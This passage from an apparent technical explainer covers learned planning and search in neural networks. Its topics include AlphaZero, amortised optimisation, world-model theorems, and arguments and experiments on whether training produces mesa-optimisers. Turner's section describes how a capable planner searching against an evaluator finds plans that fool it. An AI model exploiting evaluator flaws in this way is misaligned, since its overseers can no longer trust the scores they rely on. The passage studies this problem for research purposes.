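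Which kind of heuristic the network is depends on how the rest of the program uses its output, so examining the network alone wouldn't show it. Calling the network a "heuristic" also describes only its role in the program. Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's policy network, so its proposals may not come from simple rules.

When the policy network is used as a behavioural heuristic, a mistake produces a bad move, but when it is used as a search heuristic, a mistake usually just wastes some visits. However, if the network gives the better move a low enough probability, the search may never try it. If the policy network in the example above had given the sacrifice a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the quiet move would get the first 260 visits, and a search limited to 100 visits would never try the sacrifice. The training target would then be 100% for the quiet move,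 which would make the mistake worse. AlphaZero reduces this risk in its training games by adding random noise to the policy's probabilities, so that unlikely moves sometimes get tried.

Finding a search inside a system supports only limited conclusions. The heuristics that choose which options a planner considers can bias its decisions, even if it compares those options fairly.

### Direct and amortised computation

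Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) offers a more general way to describe the two parts of AlphaZero. A direct optimiser, such as tree search, works out a good answer for each new situation as it arises. An amortised optimiser, such as the policy network, learns from a set of situations and their solutions, and then produces an answer to a new situation in a single quick step.

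In symbols, let U(x, a) be how well action a serves the goal in situation x. A direct optimiser looks for

a* = the action a that maximises U(x, a)

each time it meets a situation x. An amortised optimiser uses a learned function f with adjustable parameters φ. Training chooses the φ that makes f(x; φ) match the solutions in the training data as closely as possible. From then on, the system simply outputs f(x; φ).

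Training a policy on search results is called "amortising" the search because it spreads the initial computation over many later uses. Suppose a search takes 100 network evaluations per position, and training a policy takes a million searched positions. That is 100 million evaluations, not counting the computation needed to update the network. Each later use of the policy takes one evaluation instead of 100, so it takes about 1.01 million uses to save as much computation as the training searches used. Amortising is therefore useful for problems that recur often and wasteful for a problem that comes up once.

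Millidge counts most machine learning as amortised in this sense, including ordinary image classifiers and reinforcement learning that trains a policy without a planner. He interprets Hubinger and colleagues' question about mesa-optimisers as whether training an amortised function will sometimes create a direct optimiser inside it, because solving the problem directly is the best way to produce the right outputs. He was uncertain about the answer.

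Like the planner in the platform game, a direct optimiser can cope with an unfamiliar situation if its model is accurate and it has enough time. An amortised one depends on how well its learned function generalises, and Millidge thinks that today's neural networks almost certainly can't generalise accurately to situations arbitrarily far from their training data. Suppose chess no longer allowed castling. A tree search using the new rules would immediately stop considering it, but the value network might still rate some positions as safe because the king could have castled out of danger under the old rules. The search could correct some of these scores by looking further ahead, while a policy network playing without search would have nothing to correct its mistakes.

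More computing power also helps direct and amortised optimisers in different ways. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best solution, while an amortised one, in Millidge's account, would at best match the distribution of solutions in its training data. That limit applies when the data is fixed. AlphaZero uses much of its computation to produce better data, and each round of search gives the policy network better moves to imitate.

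The direct optimiser uses its goal, U, every time it acts, so replacing U changes its behaviour immediately. In the amortised system, U affected only the training solutions, and f(x; φ) has no input for a new U. Some networks take a goal as input, but they amortise over goals as well as situations, so a goal unlike those in training raises the same generalisation problem as an unfamiliar situation.

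Most planners that engineers build are hybrids that combine search with learned functions. Typically, a learned policy suggests good starting points, and a learned value function lets the planner avoid following every line to the end. Millidge gives AlphaGo and EfficientZero as examples. He thinks highly capable AI will probably be a hybrid that relies mainly on amortised computation, though he says he is highly uncertain. He also sees humans as hybrids, who act mostly on habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when a task is new and they have the energy. Humans can switch between the two as needed, whereas programs like AlphaGo use their learned functions at fixed points in the search.

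A hybrid can be much harder to redirect than its search component alone. If programmers gave Leela's tree search the goal of walking the king to the far edge of the board, the search code would work unchanged. But the policy network would still propose moves that help to win, and the value network would still predict who wins. The programmers could score finished games by the new goal and run the training loop again, which would eventually produce suitable networks.

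## What the search needs from its world-model

AlphaZero does not have to learn what a move does to the board, because its engineers wrote the rules of the game into the search. A network that learned to plan without this help would also have to learn the rules, as part of its world-model. The contents of that model limit which plans the search can find, and errors in the model carry over into the plans.

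### One planning cycle

In the platform game, suppose the character stands to the left of a pit four tiles wide, with the exit on the far side. A jump clears three tiles at most. A crate stands between the character and the pit. A planner could go through these steps:

1. *Represent the situation.* The world-model supplies the positions of the character, the crate and the exit, and the width of the pit.
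2. *Propose a sequence of actions.* The world-model supplies the actions that are possible here, and a search heuristic picks some to try first: run to the edge and jump.
3. *Predict the outcome.* The world-model works out how each action changes the level. The jump ends three tiles out, and the character falls into the pit.
4. *Score the outcome.* The planner compares the prediction with its goal. The goal sets the standard, but the model has to supply the facts. A planner that is supposed to spare the vases can't do so if its model never predicts whether a vase breaks.
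5. *Revise.* The predicted jump ends one tile short, so the planner looks for a way to narrow the gap. It tries pushing the crate into the pit first. The crate fills the nearest tile, and a jump from the top of it clears the other three.

The last step is easier because the model predicts the whole path. If the model gave only a score for each plan, the planner would have no information about where the first plan went wrong.

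The prediction step is circular because what happens after the jump depends on what the agent does next, which the planner hasn't decided yet. Thane Ruthenis's *Convergence Towards World-Models* suggests two ways around this. The model can assume a default, such as doing nothing, or it can start from the actions that another heuristic recommends and let the planner correct them.

### How levels work and what this level contains

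Steps 1 and 3 use the two kinds of model that Ruthenis distinguishes. Step 1 needs the situational model, which covers the agent's immediate surroundings, such as where the crate is now and how wide this pit is. Step 3, the prediction, needs the generic model, which covers facts that hold in any level, such as how far a jump carries and whether a crate bears weight. Even with a perfect map of the level, an agent can't plan if it doesn't know what a jump does.

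Research on decision-making makes a similar division. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) distinguishes between agents that know how their environment works but have to estimate its current state and agents that don't know how it works.

An agent can use the generic model to work out the situation. Suppose 20% of doors in the game hide a trap, and when the character approaches, 90% of trapped doors click and so do 10% of safe ones. The character approaches a door and hears a click. Out of 100 doors, 18 trapped doors and 8 safe ones would click, so the probability that this door hides a trap is 18/26, or 69%. The first three percentages are generic knowledge, while the 69% applies only to this door and may change with the next observation.

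In a neural network, the weights can hold the generic model, but the situational model has to be in the activations because it changes as the game goes on. Some generic knowledge may have to be in the activations too. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that observes only its own history, with no label for its task or environment. The agent then has to hold in memory the information about the world that the label would have provided.

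### Which variables the model keeps

The planner could find the plan with the crate only because its model represented the crate as a movable object. If the model had treated the crate as part of the background, no amount of search would have produced that plan.

A model can also be too detailed, which leaves the search with too many plans to consider. At 60 frames a second and five possible inputs per frame, there are 5¹²⁰, or about 10⁸⁴, different two-second plans. If the model instead describes the game using five moves, such as "push" and "jump", there are only 625 four-move plans. Grouping button presses into moves makes the search feasible, but it also rules out any plan that depends on timing within a move.

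Ruthenis argues that distant goals need a larger model. He pictures the environment as a network of variables, each of which changes at every time step depending on the variables directly linked to it. The agent can set a few variables and observe a few, and its score depends on others. If the agent's action directly affects the variable that matters, the right action depends only on the other variables acting on it at the same moment. If the target is further away, the action's effect takes longer to reach it, and other influences interfere at every link. If three variables act on each variable, the agent has to consider up to 3 variables for a target one link away, up to 12 for two links and up to 39 for three.

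The search may need less of its world-model if some influences cancel out or if a summary can replace many details. Wentworth's conjecture about distant parts of the world, described in the previous section, is that such summaries are common. Ruthenis thinks heuristics mostly refer to high-level summaries. A chess grandmaster's heuristics, for example, refer only to moves in the current game, including possible later moves by either player. A planner might be specialised in the same way and search only the part of the world-model that deals with chess.

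On this account, new variables in the world-model enlarge the range of possible rules as well as possible plans. For example, once a system represents a projectile's path, its rules and plans can both refer to that path. The planner's goal also has to refer to the model's variables, which causes problems if the model's concepts later change.

Ruthenis goes further and argues that systems under selection pressure tend towards a complete world-model. A system starts with no information about which variables affect its feedback, so it benefits from learning about all of them. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a network has limited capacity and gradient descent does not directly reward modelling variables that never affect the training score. The argument is stronger when training feedback depends on many different things.

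### Recovering a world-model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough at a broad enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions.

They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities governing the environment don't change over time, and the agent sees the full state. The agent takes in a goal and the history so far, and it always picks the same action for the same input. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the ledge, then jump and land on the platform", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

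The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it has to satisfy a regret bound:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance of success

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof works by giving the agent choices that depend on the probability in question. Suppose a jump from a certain ledge lands on a moving platform 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to learn this from the agent's choices alone. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals, landing at most r of ten jumps or landing more than r. The two goals require different first moves, so the first move shows which one the agent chose.

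With r = 6, the chance of landing at most six jumps is 35%, so a perfect agent goes for more than six. With r = 7, the chance of landing at most seven is 62%, so it goes for at most seven. A perfect agent would switch between r = 6 and r = 7 only if the jump's success rate was between about 65% and 74%. With 100 jumps instead of ten, the range narrows to between about 69.4% and 70.4%.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, because choosing the wrong goal costs little when both are about equally likely to succeed. This makes the estimate less precise. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

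|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the jump, with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.068. With δ = 0.9 and n = 1,001, it is at most 0.065. So if the goals are very long, even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model. The bound is weak for rare events. If the jump had a 1% chance of breaking the platform, then with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 the error could be 1.5 percentage points, which is more than the risk itself, so the agent might have learned nothing about this danger.

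Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal at goals it has to achieve immediately after its first action, and prove that its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. It would prefer jumping to waiting whether their chances of success were 90% and 60% or 9% and 6%.

The researchers also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

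### Having the information and using it

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows that the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) encodes a world-model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Suppose an agent looks up its actions in a table that lists the best one for every goal and history. The experimenter's questions would recover the 70% from this agent just as they would from a planner, although looking up an action involves no prediction. A real network couldn't store a table for so many goals, so it probably uses a more compact calculation, but that calculation might still go straight from the goal and history to an action without comparing plans.

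The procedure can also miss a world-model. An agent that knows its environment well but plans badly may exceed the regret bound, even though a probe could find that knowledge in its activations.

Later work has mostly tried to weaken the theorem's assumptions. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to the requirement that the agent be competent at every goal. They prove that, for any δ below 1, any imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone will break the regret bound on some sufficiently deep goal. They instead check the model one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends only on that transition. An agent that shops on a website needs an accurate model of logging in and submitting the order form, but it can be wrong about pages it never uses.

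This gives a tighter bound where it applies. For the jump, with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.032 instead of 0.068. However, the procedure needs the true probability as an input to certify the agent's estimate. It can confirm that an agent's model is right about something the experimenter already knows, which is less useful in an environment nobody understands well.

Two other extensions deal with agents that randomise their choices or can't see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent that acts randomly must still learn its environment, provided δ is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the bound on every goal with a bound on the agent's average performance over a set of test goals.

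Nayebi's result for partly hidden environments is directly relevant to the situational model. Suppose the character has approached two identical doors, and only one of them clicked. To bet well about traps, an agent has to remember which door clicked. Nayebi proves more generally that good average performance requires an agent's memory to separate histories that call for clearly different predictions. The requirement covers only distinctions that the test goals depend on. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can recover the hidden mechanism, since different mechanisms can produce the same observations.

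### Criteria for a world-model inside a network

A definition based on choices alone can count a lookup table as containing a world-model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, reject this kind of definition and base their criteria on a network's internal activations. They note that a programmer could predict every tic-tac-toe board with a lookup table, and they don't find it helpful to call that a model of the game.

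Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images. A floor plan marked with the robot's position is a simplified picture of the room. The network contains this floor plan if a simple function of its activations gives the position a person would mark on the plan. Further conditions rule out trivial cases.

| Condition | What the experimenter checks | What it rules out |
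|---|---|---|
| Simple | A simple function, such as a weighted sum, recovers the position from the activations | A probe that works out the position itself |
| Learned | The same kind of function can't recover the position from the camera image | Information that was already plain in the input |
| Emergent | The same kind of function can't recover the position from the network's output | A task that amounts to reporting the position |
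| Causal | Changing the represented position changes the steering to match | Information that the rest of the network ignores |

The "learned" condition is stricter than it looks. Researchers have used simple functions to recover the locations of places from a language model's activations. But counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map of the world, so Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the language models learned their maps.

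A network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews illustrates the causal condition. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative continuations when researchers held the neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. The neuron influenced the tone of the text without determining each character, which is enough for a partial causal model.

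Richens and colleagues argue that this kind of test comes close to assuming the causal world-model it is supposed to establish, because a network that responds sensibly when someone edits its represented state is already behaving competently under interventions.

Li and colleagues also allow for a world-model that works only on some inputs, and they suspect that no one will find more than this in a general-purpose system. A network may combine a world-model with rules of thumb. For example, one network represents the board in the game Othello but still relies on brittle heuristics.

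Their criteria cover the state of the world and leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet all four conditions with a situational model and no generic one. Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers the effects of actions but doesn't show how, or whether, the network represents the current situation internally. To plan, a network needs to represent both the current situation and the effects of actions, and to use both to evaluate more than one candidate action.

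### Errors that compound

In a long plan, each prediction starts from the previous one, so a small error rate compounds. If a model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 steps of a plan right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. For 100 steps, it is about 13%.

Errors may not be independent. A model that is wrong about how far the character jumps will be wrong about every jump, but a plan without jumps is unaffected. A planner can also limit the damage by carrying out a few steps, observing the result and planning again. Longer steps help too. If the model can describe the same plan in four large moves instead of 20 small ones, and is still right 98% of the time for each, the chance that it predicts the whole plan correctly rises to 92%.

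*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calculates how far ahead a planner can safely look. It calls a world-model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. This is practically unavoidable in a large enough set of policies, because any two models that rank policies at all, and don't rank them identically, will rank some pair in opposite orders. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem.

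The paper then gives conditions under which such disagreements stay small. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities for a step are off by at most 2 percentage points in total. The planner can then look only about 8 steps ahead with a guarantee that no policy scores more than one unit of reward above another in the model but more than one unit below it in reality. Cutting the error to half a percentage point extends this to about 15 steps, so doubling the distance requires cutting the error to roughly a quarter. This guarantee covers the worst case among all models with that much error, and many planners will do better.

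### Errors that the search selects

Search creates another problem even when each score is right on average. Suppose a planner compares plans that are all equally good, and the error in each score follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, and that score is usually much too high.

| Plans compared | Average overrating of the best-looking plan |
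|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 3.2 standard deviations |

The choice itself does no harm here, because the plans are equally good. But overconfidence might lead the planner to make a dangerous jump when it would have been better to wait.

Usually some plans are better than others. If their real quality is normally distributed and varies as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 100 plans scores above average by about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the errors. Half of this is error and half is real quality. So more search still finds better plans, but it also overrates them more.

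The problem is worse if a few plans have enormous errors, because a large enough search will find one whose high score is almost entirely error. Learned models tend to be least reliable where they have little data, and a planner may choose plans that lead there because the model overestimates their outcomes. One pessimistic remedy, MOReL, changes the learned model so that a simulated plan gets stuck in a dead end when it reaches a situation where the model is very uncertain. This protects against errors where the model's estimated uncertainty is high, but it also rules out good plans that pass through unfamiliar situations.

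### Turner's argument against optimising evaluations

In forum essays from 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against building agents that search for plans rated highly by an evaluator, such as a learned judge or a simulation of a human. A capable search over a huge range of plans will find some that fool the evaluator. Turner thinks it is unrealistic to expect an evaluator that nothing can fool, so he considers the design itself a mistake.

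In his example, a mother wants her child to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard. Another looks for plans that his mother, as he imagines her, would judge to be hard work. As the second child gets cleverer, he finds plans that exploit flaws in his idea of her. The first child has no reason to look for such plans, because they wouldn't get him what he wants.

The first child also has to judge his plans. If he compares a thousand study plans and takes the one that looks best, he will overrate it, as we'd expect from the table, however sincere he is. But unlike the second child, he has a reason to correct his judgement when he discovers the mistake.

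Turner answers that an agent with real values wouldn't search every possible plan for the highest score. It would consider a limited number of plans that its values bring to mind and avoid lines of thought it expected to be misleading. By the figures above, comparing ten plans instead of a thousand cuts the overrating by about half. But the result then depends more on the heuristics that propose the ten plans. If training favoured those heuristics because their proposals scored well, they may already have the same errors.

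Another way to search less hard is to choose at random among the 100 best-looking plans out of 1,000. If all the plans are equally good, this reduces the overrating from 3.2 standard deviations to about 1.75. If quality varies as much as the errors do, it also reduces the average real quality of the chosen plan, from 2.3 standard deviations above the mean to 1.2. This is not worth doing if the errors are normally distributed. It makes sense only if a few plans have errors large enough to outweigh everything else, and Turner's argument depends on such plans existing and on the search being strong enough to find them.

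## When training favours an internal search

Unlike AlphaZero, an ordinary network has no search built in, so if it plans, training must have produced the planner. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on varied tasks tends to produce one, and Wentworth argues this more confidently. Vendrov argues that it mostly doesn't.

### The argument from compactness

The case for search has three premises:

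1. Doing well in varied situations takes complex behaviour, because different situations call for different actions.
2. Training favours compact solutions, meaning those that take little information to specify.
3. A search procedure plus a goal takes less information to specify than all the separate rules that would produce the same behaviour.

The third premise can hold for mazes, for example. Suppose a maze-solving program takes 2,000 bits to write down, and the route through a certain maze passes 500 junctions, each with a choice of left or right. Storing the route takes 500 bits, so for this maze alone it is shorter than the solver. Ten such routes take 5,000 bits, but the solver still takes 2,000 because it reads each maze from its input. Hubinger and colleagues point out that variety isn't strictly necessary. If the route through a single maze passed 3,000 junctions, the solver would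 also be shorter than the route, so a base optimiser with a strong enough preference for short programs might produce a system that can solve any maze after training on only one.

Training does not favour an internal search on every task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and random labels have no structure for a search to use. Search is much better suited to chess and Go, which have a vast number of positions, because the same strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of them.

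To support the second premise, Wentworth argues that a compact solution leaves more of a network's parameters free to vary, so more networks contain it. For example, if a network has 1,000 parameters, each either on or off, and a set of rules fixes 110 of them while a search fixes 100, then 2⁸⁹⁰ networks contain the rules and 2⁹⁰⁰ contain the search, 1,024 times as many. Training that picked at random among well-performing networks would nearly always produce one containing the search. But real training moves in small steps from a starting point, so these numbers are only an indirect guide to where it ends up.

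Hubinger and colleagues give other reasons why training favours compact solutions. Programmers often penalise complexity explicitly, a network of limited size has to make good use of its parameters, and networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. But Hubinger and colleagues consider it unclear how much this would favour mesa-optimisers in realistic training.

### Why recursion favours a retargetable search

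Wentworth also argues that if training favours compactness, it should favour a retargetable search, which accepts any goal, over one with a fixed goal. A search splits its problem into subproblems, and most of these have goals of their own, as in the earlier twelve-step plan. Storing a separate solver for each kind of subgoal would take a lot of space, whereas a single retargetable search can handle them all.

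This argument is about the kind of search to expect if training produces one that works through subproblems. It gives less reason to expect a search at all. The saving also depends on whether the network can reuse a single copy of the procedure. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, each layer has its own weights, so a procedure that has to run three times in succession may need three copies. The argument applies better to recurrent networks and to language models that write out their reasoning, because both can run the same weights again.

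### A toy model of varied environments

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument for search concerns where the work of finding good actions is best done. They measure this work in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options, so ten bits narrow 1,024 policies to one. The base optimiser can apply P bits during training, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy.

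The base optimiser can spend its bits on tuning rules, but then it has to divide them among the N situations. Alternatively, it can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits of its own every time it runs, whatever the situation. The total for each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible, without spending more than P.

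The paper doesn't specify f, so as an example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) = x²/4. A search twice as strong then takes four times as many bits of training to build. Strengthening the search by one more bit takes about x/2 bits of training. If those bits went to rules instead, they would add x/(2N) bits to each situation. The search is worth strengthening until x/(2N) reaches 1, so the best x is 2N.

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best search strength (x) | Cost of the search | Total per situation | Total with rules only |
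|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 502 | 500 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 30 | 60 | 900 | 63.3 | 33.3 |

With two kinds of situation, the search adds less than 1% to the total. With 30, it nearly doubles the total, because each situation gets only a thirtieth of the effort spent on rules but the full benefit of the search. With 32 or more, the whole budget goes into the search.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. If the 30 kinds fall into three groups, and one policy works throughout each group, then N is effectively 3, the best x is 6, and the search again adds less than 1%. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague, since an environment's details can vary while its overall structure stays the same.

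They also assume that the amount of optimisation needed to build a search hardly depends on N. A reader of the forum version objected that an efficient search needs knowledge of its domain, so a more varied environment would increase that amount. The authors agreed that it would vary but expected the effect to be small. If it instead rose in proportion to N, say f(x) = Nx²/40, the best x would be 20 for any number of situations, provided enough optimisation was available. For N = 30, the total would be 43.3 instead of 63.3. A search would still help, but the best search strength would no longer increase with variety.

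### Vendrov's argument from a fixed budget

Vendrov mainly objects to the second premise. The usual measure of compactness, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that performs the task, however long the program takes to run. By this measure, one of the best ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order. The program is very short, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

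Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, by contrast, looks for the parameters that give the best results within limits fixed in advance on the network's size and the number of steps the network can take. These limits rule out a short program that runs for too long, but they don't penalise a long program that fits within them.

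Vendrov's typical network can do 100 million multiply-and-add operations in each of its 50 sequential steps, or 5 billion in total. If it compares 100 plans, it can use 50 million operations on each. It could instead use all 5 billion on a single, much more refined judgement about what to do. The search is better only if choosing among 100 roughly assessed plans gives better results than that one judgement.

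Hubinger and colleagues partly agree. They expect a penalty on running time to work against mesa-optimisers, because a model with little time to run does better if its heuristics were worked out during training. They also conjecture that the smallest possible circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimiser. The disagreement is about whether the limit on computation outweighs the preference for compactness in practice.

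Both sides point out that modern networks have far more parameters than they seem to need. Vendrov concludes that nothing forces these networks to compress what they learn, while Wentworth argues that the spare parameters are what give compact solutions their advantage. Vendrov accepts that training large networks favours solutions that are simple in some sense, but he isn't sure they are simple in the way a short program is. A thousand gently varying rules, for example, might be easy for gradient descent to learn but still take a long time to write down.

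He makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as solving a new random maze each time. No shortcut works on these tasks, so search takes little more computation than any other solution, and training could favour it because it is compact.

A reader of the 2019 paper proposed a more extreme case, a game in which the player adds either A or B to a string on each turn. SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, then replaces the string with a new one that nobody can predict without running the function. In the one-player version, the player wins if the string's first binary digit is 1 after ten turns. The player can't use a rule of thumb to pick the better letter, but one who computes all four possible results of the last two turns will win about 15 games out of 16.

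Wentworth replies to Vendrov that general-purpose heuristics and subproblems let search use much less computation than comparing complete plans. Search still takes some computation, though. The network also has to store the heuristics, which takes up some of the space that search was supposed to save, or generate them, which takes more computation. And many subproblems have to be solved in order, while a network with few layers can perform only a few sequential steps. In the grocery example, the shopper has to choose a time before choosing a store.

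### Better scores, enough layers, and a way for training to get there

The dispute mixes three questions: whether a search would score better on the task, whether the network's architecture can run it, and whether training can produce it. In the game with the scrambled strings, a search clearly scores better. But SHA-256 has 64 rounds, each depending on the one before, so a network with 50 sequential steps could hardly compute a single result, let alone four. A network with enough steps could run the search, but training might still never produce it, because a network that got most of the rounds right would do no better than one that guessed.

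Hubinger and colleagues call this last problem reachability. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it can find an algorithm only through a series of partial versions that mostly get better. They suspect that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the score at all. If so, a network could have the capacity for a search that would outperform its heuristics and still never learn it.

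### Star graphs and the limits of discovery

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how much planning a network can discover when partial progress is not rewarded. Their task uses star graphs, in which several branches of equal length extend from a central node. The network receives the links in random order, along with the centre and a target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on the way to the target. For example, if the centre is 7, the branches are 7–3–9–1 and 7–5–2–8, and the target is 8, the correct answer is 5.

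A network can find the answer by working backwards from 8, since 8 is linked to 2, and 2 to 5. There is no shortcut, because all the branches look alike near the centre and the numbering changes with each graph. A network that traces back only one link knows that 2 comes before 8, but still can't tell whether to answer 3 or 5. It does no better than guessing, which is right half the time on this graph, until it can trace the whole branch.

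The researchers call the length of the branches the planning depth, so the example has a depth of 3. They trained each network at a single depth to prevent it from learning an easy version first. They tested it with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and credited it with a depth if it clearly beat guessing with at least one of these numbers of branches. None of the models in the table wrote out reasoning. Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on the task.

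| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch on 100,000 examples | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 examples | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 examples | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 examples | 5 |
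| GPT-5.4 | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |

OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. It reached a depth of 5 without examples in the prompt and 7 with them. For the other large models, examples in the prompt never gave a greater depth than fine-tuning, so Xu and colleagues treat 7 as a lower bound on what GPT-5.4 could discover.

The small transformer perfectly solved graphs of depth 3 with up to five branches, but did no better than guessing at depth 4. Adding layers (up to 32 instead of eight), width or attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the input) made no difference. During training, it usually first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. Then either its accuracy suddenly jumped to nearly 100% or it began to memorise the training graphs.

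The best evidence that the limit lies in discovering a solution comes from testing models at depths they weren't trained on. Models trained at depth 5 still beat guessing at depths up to 8, but models trained at depth 6, 7 or 8 never did. So some parameters do beat guessing at depth 8, but training at that depth fails to find them.

Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out each step of the path back from the target. These models solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. Each written step needs just one lookup and gets its own feedback, so the model can learn from partial progress. When they trained the small transformer this way and then gradually removed the written steps, it reached depth 6 on graphs with two branches, twice the depth it had reached unaided. So the limit at depth 3 was due at least partly to training rather than the architecture.

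The exact depths in the table are less reliable than the general pattern. GPT-4o solved depth 5 with 2, 3, 5 and 10 branches but only guessed with 4, which suggests that discovery depends partly on luck. The larger models also had far fewer training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

It is also debatable whether the networks learned a search. The small transformer's attention concentrated on the links between the target and the centre, in backward order, as expected if it traced the path back. There is only one way back from the target, so this procedure has no alternatives to compare. Vendrov probably wouldn't call it a search, but it fits Wentworth's definition in a limited way because it accepts any target and returns a first step towards it. The experiment shows how many dependent planning steps a network can learn at once. A procedure that also had to compare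 candidates would probably be harder to learn.

### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Two earlier experiments seemed to contradict each other. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced the star-graph task and found that networks failed at it completely. They trained the networks to write the whole path, such as 7, 5, 2, 8. In ordinary language-model training, a network predicts each item given the correct earlier items. Once it is given 5, it can find 2 by looking up the onward link, without using the target.

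They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every node except the first, so the network gets feedback about looking ahead only from that node. When it produces a path on its own, it can follow a branch but has to guess which one to start on. Hiding the correct nodes during training helped in some settings, though *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this did not work consistently.

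Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got a much better result from a transformer with only six layers. They used more general graphs, in which a node can have several links in and out, and again asked for the next step towards a goal. They designed the training data so that rules of thumb wouldn't work, and included equal shares of problems needing each number of look-ahead steps from one to 20. The network solved new problems almost perfectly. A network trained on ordinary random graphs, where most problems need only one or two steps, failed when it had to look further ahead.

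They traced how information moved through the trained network and found signs of an efficient method, in which the network keeps a set of reachable nodes for each node. If node 1 can reach 3 and node 3 can reach 5, the next layer records that 1 can reach 5. The distance these sets cover can double at every layer, so six layers are in principle enough for 64 steps. The network updates all the sets at the same time. This weakens Vendrov's argument for tasks of this kind, because a parallel search needs few sequential steps.

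Xu and colleagues reconcile the two results by distinguishing the strategies a network can run from those training can find. Saparov and colleagues' data included easy problems, so the network could learn to combine two links and then repeat that operation on harder problems. Networks trained at only one depth don't get this help. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment, the cheat also leaves the network with only the first node to learn from, which is the problem that Xu and colleagues set. Their small transformer does learn the strategy at depth 3, so the failure isn't complete.

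The amount of training data may also be part of the explanation, along with the mixture of easy and hard problems. Saparov and colleagues trained on 883 million examples, nearly 9,000 times as many as Xu and colleagues used for their small transformer. Xu and colleagues can't rule out that more data would raise the limit, but they think it unlikely because the failures were abrupt and extra data didn't help the open models. Training on hundreds of millions of graphs of one fixed depth would settle the question.

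Even with the favourable mixture, Saparov and colleagues found that training succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and almost never for the largest ones. Larger networks were no better at finding the solution, and having the model write out its steps didn't fully solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues' models easily reached depth 20 in writing, but they only had to follow the single path back. In a general graph, a search runs into dead ends and has to keep track of where it has been.

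Theoretical results show the same gap between being able to run a search and learning to run one. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead in a graph, or 33 steps with eight layers. The proof constructs suitable weights and lets the network get wider as the graph grows, so it doesn't establish whether training would find them. They also prove that training can teach a two-layer transformer to search by following one route until it fails and then going back to try another. But that proof requires carefully arranged training examples with every step written out.

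### Arithmetic without an algorithm

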